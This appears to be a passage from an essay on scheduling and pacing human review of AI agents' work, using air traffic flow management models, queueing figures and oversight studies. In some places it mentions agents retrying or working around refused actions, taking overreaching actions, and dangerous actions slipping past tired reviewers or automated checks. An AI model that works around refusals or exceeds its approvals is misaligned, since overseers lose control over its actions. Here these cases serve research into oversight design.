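subject to Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ = 1 for every flight i, and Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for every period j

Xᵢⱼ is 1 if flight i lands in period j and 0 otherwise. Gᵢⱼ is the cost of holding flight i so that it lands in period j, and Kⱼ is the number of landings available in that period. The first condition assigns each flight exactly one landing period, and the second keeps the number of landings in each period within capacity. The cheapest solutions tend to hold small aircraft and regional airlines, whose delays cost less, while wide-body jets leave on time. A company that ranked agent tasks purely by the cost of delay could likewise leave one team's tasks waiting all day.

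Planners usually don't know the capacity, because it depends on the weather. Richetta and Odoni (1993), in *Solving Optimally the Static Ground-Holding Policy Problem in Air Traffic Control*, solved the problem for one airport with a few possible scenarios, each with its own probability. The planner fixes all the holds before knowing which scenario will occur, and minimises

c₁ × Σₜ Hₜ + c₂ × Σₛ pₛ Σₜ Wₛₜ

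Hₜ is the number of flights held on the ground in period t, pₛ is the probability of scenario s, and Wₛₜ is the number of aircraft circling in period t under scenario s. Wₛₜ equals the number still circling from the previous period plus new arrivals, minus those that land.

*The Single Airport Static Stochastic Ground Holding Problem* (Rikfin, 1998) gives a small example in which two flights are due in the same period. There is a 40% chance that the airport will have room for neither, a 30% chance that it will have room for one, and a 30% chance that it will have room for both. A flight that waits, on the ground or in the air, lands one period later.

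| Flights released on time | Periods of ground delay | Expected periods of air delay | Cheapest if air delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | More than 2.5 times as much as ground delay |
| One | 1 | 0.4 | Between 1.43 and 2.5 times as much |
| Both | 0 | 1.1 | Less than 1.43 times as much |

Releasing both flights produces the least total delay, because no landing capacity goes unused. But it is the cheapest choice only if circling costs little more than waiting at the gate. Liu and colleagues assume that circling costs 2.5 times as much, and at that ratio releasing one flight costs the same as releasing none.

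Rikfin also shows that planning around the single most likely forecast can be a mistake, however much air delay costs. In one example, a flight is due in each of seven periods and the airport will be closed for four periods in a row. The closure is most likely to start immediately, but the probability of that is only 40%. A planner who assumes an immediate closure holds the first four flights until the airport reopens, which delays the later ones too. This causes 22 periods of ground delay and an expected 2.8 periods of air delay. Sending one flight to arrive in the first period, one in the seventh and the rest after that causes only 20 periods of ground delay and an expected 1.8 of air delay. The same kind of uncertainty arises when a reviewer expects to lose half a day to a customer's problem but doesn't know when it will begin.

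It is often better to postpone some of the decisions. *Dynamic solution to the ground-holding problem in air traffic control* (Richetta and Odoni, 1994) lets planners revise holds as forecasts change. Bertsimas and Odoni show the benefit with two flights that are due to land in the same period, though one must leave a period before the other. There is a 56% chance that only one can land on time. Holding the first costs $1,000, holding the second costs $1,100, and circling costs twice as much.

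A planner who has to decide everything at the start should hold the first flight, which costs $1,000, because releasing both would cost $1,120 on average. If the planner can wait, it is better to release the first flight and decide about the second once the forecast is more accurate. There is a 40% chance that the outlook will be bad and the second flight will have to wait, which costs $1,100. Otherwise both fly, and there is a 40% chance that the first has to circle, which costs $2,000. The expected cost is 0.4 × 1,100 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 2,000 = $920.

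This favours long flights, which have to leave before the forecast is reliable, and puts more of the delay on short ones. For the same reason, a manager of agents would do better to start long tasks on time and hold the short ones.

### The launch hold

A launch hold applies this method to finished-work review, with the agent's run time in place of the flying time.

1. List the review slots that the group's declared capacity allows.
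2. Set aside enough of them for finished work already in line and for tasks already running.
3. Give each new task the next free slot, in the order people requested them.
4. Subtract the expected run time from the slot, plus a margin if the run time is uncertain.
5. Start the agent at the resulting time.
6. When a slot becomes free, move later tasks forward if they can still finish in time.

If a task needs both a security review and a billing review, the scheduler should find both slots before it sets the start time. Otherwise a delay in one group will leave an unexpected gap in the other's timetable.

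Suppose people request eight tasks at 9:00. Each takes an agent 30 minutes, and the only reviewer needs 15 minutes for each result. If all eight start immediately, they finish at 9:30. The first result goes straight to review, the second waits 15 minutes, and the eighth waits 105 minutes. The average wait is 52.5 minutes, and the last review begins at 11:15.

With a launch hold, the review slots run every 15 minutes from 9:30 to 11:15. Each agent starts half an hour before its slot, so the starts run from 9:00 to 10:45. The last review still begins at 11:15 and the average wait is still 52.5 minutes, but the tasks wait before starting instead of after finishing.

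### When moving the delay is worth it

The eight tasks wait 420 minutes in total under either plan. If each minute of waiting carries a penalty of h before a task starts and f after it finishes, the launch hold reduces the total penalty by 420 × (f − h). In aviation, f is higher than h because aircraft burn fuel while they wait in the air. A finished code change burns no fuel, but there are several other reasons to make tasks wait at the start, although nobody seems to have measured how much they matter for agents' work.

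Finished work goes stale because the agent writes its change for the version of the code that existed when it started. Suppose that all eight tasks change the same program and that each result joins the shared code when its review ends. If they all start at 9:00, the eighth agent starts from code that has none of the other seven changes. With the launch hold, it starts at 10:45 from code that has five of them and lacks only two. Across all eight tasks, the total number of earlier changes missing from the agents' starting code falls from 28 to 13. If each missing change has a 10% chance of causing a conflict, expected conflicts fall from 2.8 to 1.3. Someone has to resolve each conflict, or run the task again and review the new result. The benefit is small for tasks in unrelated parts of the code, which rarely conflict.

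Holding tasks also gives people time to use what they learn. If the first review, which ends at 9:45, reveals a mistake in the instructions that all eight tasks share, someone can correct the instructions before the other five tasks start. If all eight had started at 9:00, every result would contain the mistake. People can also withdraw a request that no longer matters, perhaps because a colleague has fixed the bug by hand.

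The last reason is that reviewers are tempted to hurry when finished work piles up. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) describes a session that goes well with two agents, grows to four, and by noon has turned into "just accepting output", which feels productive at the time. This is one engineer's account, but it fits the evidence from testers and patent examiners.

A launch hold may relieve less of this pressure than it seems to, because the held tasks still form a queue and a reviewer who knows that seven colleagues are waiting may rush anyway. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the harm from delay cuts checking short, so holding helps only if a delay before a task starts does less harm than a delay after it finishes.

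### A small stock of finished work

The example assumed that every task runs for exactly 30 minutes. Suppose instead that run times are spread evenly between 20 and 40 minutes. If each agent starts 30 minutes before its slot, half the tasks finish late, by five minutes on average, and the reviewer may have nothing to do. If each starts 40 minutes before, no task is late and the reviewer always has work, but finished tasks wait ten minutes on average. At four tasks an hour, Little's law then gives an average queue of about two-thirds of a finished task.

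The best margin depends on what an idle reviewer costs. Let i be the cost of an idle minute, and f, as before, the cost of a minute that finished work spends waiting. Starting the agent one minute earlier adds f if the task would have been ready anyway, and saves i if it would have been late. The two balance when the chance of finishing by the slot is

i/(i + f)

If leaving the reviewer idle for a minute is nine times as bad as leaving a finished task waiting for a minute, the agent should start early enough to be ready 90% of the time, in this case 38 minutes before the slot. The formula assumes that the reviewer waits for that task. If the reviewer can take any finished task, they can review an early one when another is late, so the margin can be smaller.

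Agent run times can vary much more than this. If tasks take 30 minutes on average but only nine in ten finish within an hour, starting each one an hour before its scheduled review leaves about two finished tasks waiting at any time.

Flow managers sometimes build up a similar stock on purpose. *Analysis of Demand Uncertainty Effects in Ground Delay Programs* (Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, 2001) describes how flow managers plan a higher arrival rate for the first period or two, so that a few aircraft are circling nearby if a gap opens. This is called a managed arrival reservoir. In the paper's optimisation model, the best plan used several smaller bursts of extra aircraft instead of one large burst at the start. AVweb's *Holding Improves Efficiency?*, an older article for pilots, gives 5 to 15 minutes of circling as the ideal, because it keeps the final approach full.

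Ball and colleagues also simulated how cancellations, unexpected flights and deviations from the assigned arrival time affect the queue in the air. Deviations had the greatest effect. In the main case, flights arrived anywhere from 5 minutes early to 15 minutes late, with every time in that range equally likely. If this result carries over to agents, better estimates of run time would shrink the stock more than better predictions of which tasks will fail.

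### Failed tasks, empty slots and urgent work

A task that fails and leaves nothing to review resembles a cancelled flight. If 15% of tasks end this way, filling four review slots an hour requires starting about 4.7 tasks an hour. Ball and colleagues tested the same idea for an airport that could land 30 aircraft an hour and lost 15% of its flights to cancellations. Planning for more than 30 reduced total delay until the airport was nearly full. After that, extra flights only moved delay from the ground to the air. Someone may still need a failed agent task's review slot to work out what went wrong, and that time should be counted as review work.

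The slot determines when the agent starts, but the reviewer need not take tasks in slot order. A task that finishes early joins the stock awaiting review, and the reviewer can take it when free. Controllers similarly land aircraft roughly in the order they arrive.

A slot that its holder won't use should go to someone else. After issuing a flight's slot, the European software searches every minute for a better one. American airlines can exchange slots through a procedure called Compression. Ball and colleagues credit Compression and related changes with avoiding more than six million minutes of assigned ground delay from January 1998 to 2001. One of those changes bases each airline's share of slots on its original timetable, which removed airlines' reasons for withholding accurate flight information. A company could similarly let a team that cancels an agent task use the slot for another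 of its own tasks, although teams would then be more tempted to request slots they may not need.

A freed review slot is useful only if a task can be ready in time to fill it. In an example from AVweb, ten flights from New York run half an hour late. Aircraft waiting at distant airports cannot arrive soon enough to fill the gap, so managers use flights held nearby. Similarly, an agent task that takes 30 minutes cannot fill a review slot that opens in ten minutes. Only work from the stock of finished tasks, or a very short task held ready for the purpose, can fill it.

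Some requests will no longer be needed by the time they can start. Under certain European restrictions, an operator facing a long delay receives a provisional take-off time and has 20 minutes to confirm it, or the slot goes to another flight. The person who requested a long-held agent task could get a similar request to confirm shortly before the task starts.

Urgent work needs reserved slots. In Europe, when a restriction allows 20 or more flights an hour, about 5% of its slots are reserved for flights whose plans change after they have received a slot. The software returns unused ones to the general list two and a quarter hours before the slot time. A reviewer who handles four tasks an hour for seven hours has 28 slots, so a 5% reserve would be one or two a day. The scheduler could release an unclaimed slot about 40 minutes before it starts, in time for an agent to do a held task.

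Without a reserve, an urgent task that moves ahead of six waiting tasks delays each of them by 15 minutes. Exempt tasks therefore have to count towards the hourly rate. If half the slots go to tasks marked urgent, the remaining tasks move at half the speed.

### Limits on work in progress

Many people who run agents use simpler limits that need no timetable. Osmani usually runs three or four agents at once, and for a two-hour session with three, chooses tasks whose results will each take half an hour to review. Review takes up 90 of the 120 minutes, which leaves a quarter of the session for everything else, close to the 30% that European planners leave controllers.

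GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the limits in a system that runs agents on software projects. By default, the system runs one agent job at a time for each AI engine and stops the agent after 20 minutes. A project can also limit how often each person may start a run, for example to five times an hour, though people with write access are exempt unless the project changes that setting. GitHub cancels runs above this limit instead of queueing them, so the person has to request the run again.

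These controls exist mainly to prevent runaway agents and save computing resources. They do little to protect reviewers. Even if only one agent runs at a time, five-minute jobs could produce 12 results an hour, and the reviewer in the example can check only four of them.

A limit on work in progress is closer to a launch hold. Each task counts toward the limit from when the agent starts until the review ends, and once the limit is reached, a new task can start only when a review ends. At four tasks an hour, with each task spending 30 minutes with the agent and 15 with the reviewer, Little's law gives a limit of three. Three of the eight tasks therefore start at 9:00, and the fourth starts at 9:45, when the first review ends. The last review again begins at 11:15. Finished work waits an average of 5.6 minutes for review, and the limit doesn't require predicting run times.

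The table compares the rules when the day goes as planned and when one of the two estimates is wrong. The reviewer takes finished work as soon as possible in every case.

| Rule | Average wait after finishing, as planned | If agents take 15 minutes, not 30 | If reviews take 30 minutes, not 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks start at 9:00 | 52.5 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 105 minutes |
| At most two agents run at once | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
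| Launch hold, one start every 15 minutes | 0 | 0 | 52.5 minutes |
| At most three tasks in progress | 5.6 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

A limit on running agents is the most fragile of the three restrictions, because a faster model raises the output of the same two agents. The launch hold works well with faster agents but keeps starting tasks on schedule even when the reviewer has fallen behind. The limit on work in progress slows new starts automatically, since a new task starts only when a review ends.

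Under that limit, a task that runs for six hours occupies one of the three places the whole time, although it needs only 15 minutes of review. The limit also doesn't account for working hours, so three tasks may finish in the evening and go stale overnight. A launch hold would instead start them the next morning, in time for the first reviews.

A limit on work in progress is probably enough for one person with tasks of similar length. A timetable is more useful for a larger group with long tasks and shared reviewers. The group can also add a safeguard, such as starting no new tasks while more than two finished ones are waiting for review.

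### The cost of idle agents

Starting all eight tasks at 9:00 does not get any of them through review sooner, because the reviewer works without a break from 9:30 under either plan. It only produces results that nobody has time to read, and an agent whose work goes stale may have to do it again. A reviewer's time costs more than an agent's, so a launch hold needs a small stock of finished work to keep the reviewer from sitting idle.

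The objection is stronger when holds are too cautious. Rikfin reports that the FAA's capacity forecasts seemed closer to the worst case than to the average, which kept aircraft on the ground when they could have flown and landed. A group that plans around its slowest day will waste reviewers' time in the same way. The objection also applies to work that doesn't go stale, such as summaries of old documents. For this work f is about equal to h, so holding gains nothing, and people may prefer to have the drafts early. The same is true of experiments run only to find out whether an idea is feasible.

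A launch hold also does not have to leave agents idle, because it restricts only tasks that will need a reviewer. During the hold, agents can test changes already waiting for review, or attempt one task in several ways and submit only the version that performs best. Both use more agent time but no extra review slots.

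## Pacing requests for approval while agents run

A launch hold controls when agents start, but not when they stop to ask permission. Five agents that started at well-spaced times can all need an answer in the same minute. Flow managers face the same problem with aircraft already in the air, and use metering to space them out before they reach a crowded point.

### Fixed gaps and scheduled times

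The simplest kind of metering is a fixed gap between aircraft in the same stream. FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* defines miles-in-trail as the number of miles required between aircraft that have something in common, such as their destination. Minutes-in-trail sets the gap in minutes, and controllers normally use it where they have no radar. With a gap of 20 nautical miles, aircraft flying at 480 knots pass 2.5 minutes apart, or 24 an hour. At 400 knots, only 20 pass each hour.

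A fixed gap controls only one stream. Two well-spaced streams can still each deliver an aircraft to the merge point at the same moment. The gap also delays aircraft when the other stream is empty.

Time-based metering instead gives each aircraft a time to cross a set point. In an example from FAA's *NextGen Uses Time to Minimize Delays at Busy Airports*, software predicts that three flights to Newark will reach the edge of New York's terminal airspace at 11:00. One keeps that time, and the other two get 11:05 and 11:10. According to FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)*, the schedule adds spacing only where aircraft need it, and facilities must use metering rather than miles-in-trail where feasible.

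An aircraft that would arrive too early has to lose time under either method. Controllers can slow it down, lengthen its path with extra turns, or make it circle. *Measuring Performance of Initial Ground-based Interval Management* (Lascara, Weitz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an aircraft that has to lose five minutes and loses two before each of two distant points and one before the last. As the aircraft approaches each point, the software freezes its crossing time to give controllers a fixed target. The schedule only ever delays aircraft, because slowing down is easier than catching up. The FAA's *Section 1. General* requires controllers to meet these times within a minute, but keeping aircraft safely apart comes first.

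Approval requests are easier to hold than aircraft because an agent can usually pause until someone answers. A queue can release requests one by one without predicting when they will arrive. But it has to cover every agent that shares a reviewer, for the same reason that fixed gaps between aircraft fail where streams of traffic merge. If ten agents may each ask once every ten minutes, the reviewer can still receive 60 requests an hour.

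### A token bucket for requests

Suppose one person on duty answers routine requests, with a declared capacity of 20 an hour, and needs 30 seconds for each. Four rules could pace the work:

1. All requests go into one queue, where agents take turns, so that an agent with five requests doesn't get five answers in a row.
2. Showing a request to the reviewer uses up one token. A bucket holds at most five tokens and gains one every four minutes.
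3. The reviewer gets at least one minute from the start of one request to the start of the next.
4. No agent may have more than three requests shown in any 30 minutes.

The second rule is a token bucket, a method for limiting traffic on computer networks. It allows a short burst after a quiet spell but limits the total. The bucket holds five tokens, each request uses one, and a new token is added every four minutes. The reviewer therefore sees at most 5 + t/4 requests in any period of t minutes, or 20 in any 60 minutes. Adding a token every three minutes would allow 25 in an hour, because the bucket may start full and would gain another 20 tokens.

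Now suppose ten requests arrive at 10:00, when the bucket is full. Agent A, which runs several steps at once, sends five of them, and agents B to F send one each.

| Time | Request shown | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A's first | 5 | 4 |
| 10:01 | B | 4 | 3 |
| 10:02 | C | 3 | 2 |
| 10:03 | D | 2 | 1 |
| 10:04 | E | 2 (one added) | 1 |
| 10:05 | F | 1 | 0 |
| 10:08 | A's second | 1 (one added) | 0 |
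| 10:12 | A's third | 1 (one added) | 0 |

Agent A has reached its limit, so its fourth request waits until 10:30 and its fifth until 10:38. Meanwhile, its owner might find out why it makes so many requests. If the queue had taken requests in order of arrival, with no limit per agent, A's five requests would have gone first and F would have waited 20 minutes instead of five. Another reason to limit each source as well as the total is that a burst of requests can wear a reviewer down.

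Pacing delays approvals. Without it, the reviewer could have dealt with all ten requests in five minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a one-minute gap makes people read more carefully, and Anthropic's study of paid testers did not look at the pace of prompts. A group could plant errors to test whether its own gap helps. GitHub's agent system has fixed delays of ten seconds between assignments to agents and five between the workflows they start, but these spread the load on computers and are far too short to help a person.

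A token bucket also can't fix a steady excess of requests. Suppose ten agents each work for 20 minutes, on average, before they need an answer, then stop until they get it. If they never had to wait, they would send 30 requests an hour, twice the bucket's long-run rate. The queue can't grow beyond ten, because a waiting agent sends nothing more. By Little's law, each agent gets an answer about every 40 minutes and spends half its time waiting. With twenty agents, each would wait for about 60 minutes out of every 80, and the group would get no more answers per hour than before.

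American flow managers must watch the delays that metering causes in the air and act when controllers can no longer absorb them. The equivalent for agents would be to hold new tasks whenever approval requests wait longer than, say, ten minutes on average.

### Three ways to ask less often

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems ask users to approve actions while the agent runs. They note that a single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of requests.

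Suppose a billing task produces 24 approval requests: 14 edits to project files, 8 deletions of old temporary tables, one release to the live system, and one unforeseen change to an access setting. A reviewer needs 30 seconds to answer a single request, two minutes for a list of the eight deletions, and five minutes for a plan of the whole task. These figures are invented to show how the methods differ.

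| Method | Requests | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 24 | 12 minutes |
| Group the deletions | 17 | 10 minutes |
| Let the file edits go ahead | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Group the deletions and let the edits go ahead | 3 | 3 minutes |
| Ask once about a plan, then about anything outside it | 2 | 5.5 minutes |

The plan produces the fewest requests but not the least work. A token bucket that deducted one token for any request would therefore reward agents for combining everything into one long question. Deducting tokens based on expected reading time avoids this.

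The most common approach is to let low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system of agents for scientific computing, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could loosen their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

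Deciding which actions count as low-risk is difficult. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too coarse, the system blocks safe actions, but overly fine categories are hard to maintain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle category that notifies the user and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel the action, which doesn't help if the user is away.

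Reviewers also need some of the saved time later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside a project can go ahead because people can review them in version control, the record of every change to the code. The check then happens after the work is finished instead of at an approval request, so someone has to reserve time for it.

Grouping works best when the actions are the same and only the target differs. The reviewer needs to see what the group will do as well as the list of commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A reviewer can also miss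 one bad item in a long group, so anything unusual belongs in a separate request.

The loosest form of grouping approves actions in advance, through a button such as "always allow". Wang and colleagues warn that this widens the agent's permissions without the user noticing. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. It counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired.

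Agents also ask unnecessary questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested hard limits on clarifying questions in customer-service tasks, using eight language models and simulated customers. They measured the burden on the customer's attention by counting questions, giving extra weight to those that were hard to read or unnecessary. Limits of one, two and three questions per task reduced this burden by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score, but only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a hard limit, reduced the burden by 16%.

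Once they reached the limit, these agents carried on without asking. That may be fine when the question is which colour a customer prefers, but an agent that has used up its approval requests must not delete a database table without approval. The experiment exempted confirmations required by the rules from the limit.

### Approving a plan

A plan lets a person object before the agent has done any work. It also seems to get more attention, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts.

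That difference does not show that people judge plans better than commands, because nobody checked which plans and commands deserved rejection. If 39% of plans were unsuitable and 3% of commands were dangerous, both rates could reflect perfect judgement. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with, or may use plans for harder tasks.

The 39% rejection rate is also per plan, while the 3% rate is per prompt, and a task may have one plan but dozens of prompts. If users rejected each prompt independently with a 3% chance, a task with 16 prompts would have at least one rejection 39% of the time, the same as a single plan. Rejections probably cluster in particular tasks, which would lower that figure, but the gap per task is still much smaller than 39% against 3%. A fair test would plant the same fault in a plan and in a command, and compare how often people catch it in each.

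An approved plan is also useful only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Many drafted plans with their agents, partly to reduce later checking. But several then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the work. It is safer for software to compare each action with the approved plan and request approval for anything outside it, such as the change to the access setting in the billing task.

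Even then, decisions made in advance can be too generous. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies written beforehand blocked fewer overreaching actions than asking people to approve each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. A plan is more specific than a policy, so it may do better, but the result is a reason to keep separate approval requests for the most damaging steps. In another study they cite, 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, though a preference is weak evidence of how many errors people catch.

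### A simulated reviewer who tires

With fewer requests, more actions go ahead unchecked. In June 2026, Emre Turan simulated this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 agent actions labelled by hand. Turan judged 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Other people might have drawn these lines differently. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of stopping a dangerous action is

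reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has seen so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, but has only a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards. Turan tried each threshold and counted the dangerous actions that the software let pass or the reviewer missed.

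| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, a reviewer who sees every action stops fewer dangerous ones than a reviewer who sees about two-thirds of the actions. This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to real people. The share of dangerous actions that gets through is high because the set is deliberately hard. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, some are disguised, and the scoring software often fails to distinguish them from safe ones. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which lowers the share that gets through. The paid testers, however, missed most dangerous commands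 even early in a session.

The best setting exceeds the reviewer's capacity, sending 80 requests when C is 25. A dangerous action always gets through if nobody checks it, while even an exhausted reviewer stops one in five. Asking about a suspicious action is therefore worthwhile in the model unless the request would take too much attention from later ones.

The simulated reviewer never recovers, which is an important gap in the model when it is applied to pacing. Spreading the 125 requests over a week would not change the outcome, so the results support making fewer requests but not spreading them out. The order of requests matters, however. If all 83 dangerous actions came first, the formula implies that about 37% would get through with C at 25, even if the reviewer saw every request. No real system could sort them that well, but a queue that shows the riskiest requests first should get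 some of the benefit.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulated a reviewer who tires, and the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

### What the agent does while it waits

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares ways to handle unanswered approval requests. A harness, the program around a language model that carries out the model's actions, can treat silence as a refusal after a set time, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. A time limit keeps the task moving, but requests can be refused without the person deciding. Waiting leaves the decision to the person but can stall the task. Four of the five harnesses whose behaviour Joshi noted wait indefinitely.

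Joshi recommends a different rule for runs that nobody is watching, such as a scheduled job at night. The harness should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and tell the agent that nobody is available to approve it, because otherwise the request could wait forever. People who set up such jobs therefore have to decide in advance what the agent may do.

During the day, an agent can often do other useful work while it waits for approval. The billing agent can write tests while it waits for permission to delete a table, as long as it does nothing that assumes the answer will be yes. Some actions can't wait for an answer and must be handled another way.

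After a refusal, the agent should look for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code does this when its automatic check blocks an action, and it brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Joshi adds that the refusal should name who or what refused and state that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" can lead the agent to try again or work around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject either one action or the whole approach. If a reviewer wants no tables deleted, rejecting the whole approach once could prevent seven more requests.

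### When an approval should expire

An aircraft with an assigned release time must be airborne no more than two minutes before or one minute after that time. If it misses this window, its gap in the traffic may be gone. Approvals for agents can also go out of date. At 10:05 a reviewer might approve deleting an empty table, but by the time the agent deletes it at 14:00, another program may have filled it with data.

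Approval for a single action should expire after a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, or immediately if the thing being acted on changes. For example, when an agent asks to delete a table, software can record the table's state, then check for changes just before the deletion. Approval for a plan has to last longer, but it should expire when the task ends.

One approval should not count as permission for the next similar action. Anthropic studied dangerous actions that its automatic check had missed and found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier. Under Joshi's rule for commands that run outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works, a standing approval covers only an exact copy of the approved command, so changing even one character produces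 a new request.

Unanswered requests also need to expire. Under Joshi's rule, if someone stops a task, the harness withdraws the task's open requests, so that a late click on "allow" has no effect, and tells the agent that nobody refused them. A request may also become pointless after half an hour in the queue, because the agent has found another way or a colleague has already deleted the table. The agent should check whether the request is still needed before it reaches the reviewer.

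## Routing work among reviewers and automated checks

Holding and metering control when work reaches a reviewer. If one group is overloaded while another has time to spare, it may be better to change who reviews the work. In aviation, flow managers can shift work between controllers by sending flights around a crowded sector, or by splitting the sector so that more controllers share its traffic.

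### Rerouting flights and splitting sectors

European planners test a reroute before using it, in case it would only move the congestion elsewhere. Under the bad-weather procedure in Eurocontrol's *Network Capacity and Weather based operations 2025*, they choose a prepared set of alternative routes, simulate where the traffic would go, and only then apply the routes.

Splitting a sector takes more preparation, because someone has to staff the new one. Planners usually settle sector configurations between a day and a week ahead, according to the *C.5.3 ATFM Policy Review* by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. The guide *ATM Sector Management* gives expected traffic above a threshold, such as 90%, as a typical reason to open another sector. It recommends splitting for traffic with peaks and lulls, and other measures where traffic is even all day.

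Beiser and colleagues compared delaying flights, rerouting them and splitting sectors in small simulated cases of 10 to 100 flights. They gave the planning program 30 minutes per case. In the limited versions of rerouting and splitting, the program had four prepared options for each flight or sector.

| Measures the program could use | Average overload left | Average total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0 hours |
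| Limited rerouting | 85 | 0 hours |
| Limited splitting | 63 | 0 hours |
| Delay | 35 | 328 hours |
| Delay, limited rerouting and limited splitting | 23 | 211 hours |
| Delay, unrestricted rerouting and unrestricted splitting | 112 | 181 hours |

Delay removed more overload than either of the other two measures alone, but combining all three removed even more and cut the delay by a third. Limited splitting made the largest difference on average across all 27 combinations in the study. With unrestricted choice, the program had too many possibilities to search in the time available and did worse than no plan. A review group would probably also do better with a short list of agreed alternatives than with a free choice every time. The model overstates the benefit of splitting because dividing a sector in two can double its capacity, while real sectors lose some of that gain to coordination.

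In agent work, adding a reviewer is the equivalent of splitting a sector. Suppose one person receives four changes an hour and needs 12 minutes for each, with c² = 1. Each change then waits 48 minutes on average. If a second reviewer joins and they divide the work by subject, each receives two changes an hour and the average wait falls to 8 minutes. If both can review anything and share one queue, it falls to about 2 minutes. Coordination reduces the gain. If changes that touch both subjects raise the average review time to 15 minutes, the average wait with separate queues is 15 minutes instead of 8.

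An extra reviewer also has to be arranged in advance. Someone who joins during an overload first has to learn what the agents have been doing from the reviewer who is already too busy.

### Matching changes to reviewers

If each item goes to the reviewer most likely to judge it correctly, a person who is better than everyone else at everything gets all the work, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their method assigns a whole batch at once while limiting how much work each person gets.

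For each case, software estimates the probability Pᵢₐ that reviewer a would decide case i correctly. An automated classifier counts as one more reviewer. The software then looks for the assignment that will

maximise Σᵢ Σₐ Pᵢₐ Aᵢₐ

subject to Σₐ Aᵢₐ = 1 for every case i, and Σᵢ Aᵢₐ ≤ Hₐ for every reviewer a

Aᵢₐ is 1 if reviewer a gets case i and 0 otherwise, and Hₐ is the number of cases reviewer a can take from the batch. This assignment problem has the same form as the ground-holding problem, with reviewers in place of landing periods. If some errors are worse than others, they get more weight in the estimates.

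Suppose four changes arrive in the order shown below, and Ana and Ben each have time to review two. The invented figures show the expected damage from errors that each reviewer would miss.

| Change | If Ana reviews it | If Ben reviews it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration | $300 | $320 | $20 |
| Text on a help page | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Billing rule | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| Login code | $150 | $350 | $200 |

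Ana is the better reviewer for all four changes. If each change goes to the best person who still has time, she gets the migration and the help page, Ben gets the other two, and the expected damage is $1,060. If Ana instead takes the billing rule and the login code, the expected damage falls to $590, close to the $560 expected if she had time for everything. Ben should review the migration, even though it is the riskiest change for Ana to review, because he would do it almost as well as she would.

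The best reviewer for a change also depends on how long each reviewer's queue is. Suppose a fifth change arrives while Ben is free and Ana has three hours of work waiting. The expected damage is $100 if Ana reviews it and $160 if Ben does, and each hour of delay costs $30. Waiting for Ana brings the total to $190, so Ben should review it now. If Ana's queue were only an hour long, the total would be $130 and the change should wait for her.

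Alves and colleagues tested their method on fraud alerts from a set of synthetic bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. The method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost 1 unit and wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost 0.057, random assignment cost 4.0 units per hundred alerts. A rival method that gave each alert to the best analyst who still had capacity cost 3.63, and assigning the whole batch together cost 3.40. In one of the six scenarios, the method was not clearly better than random assignment.

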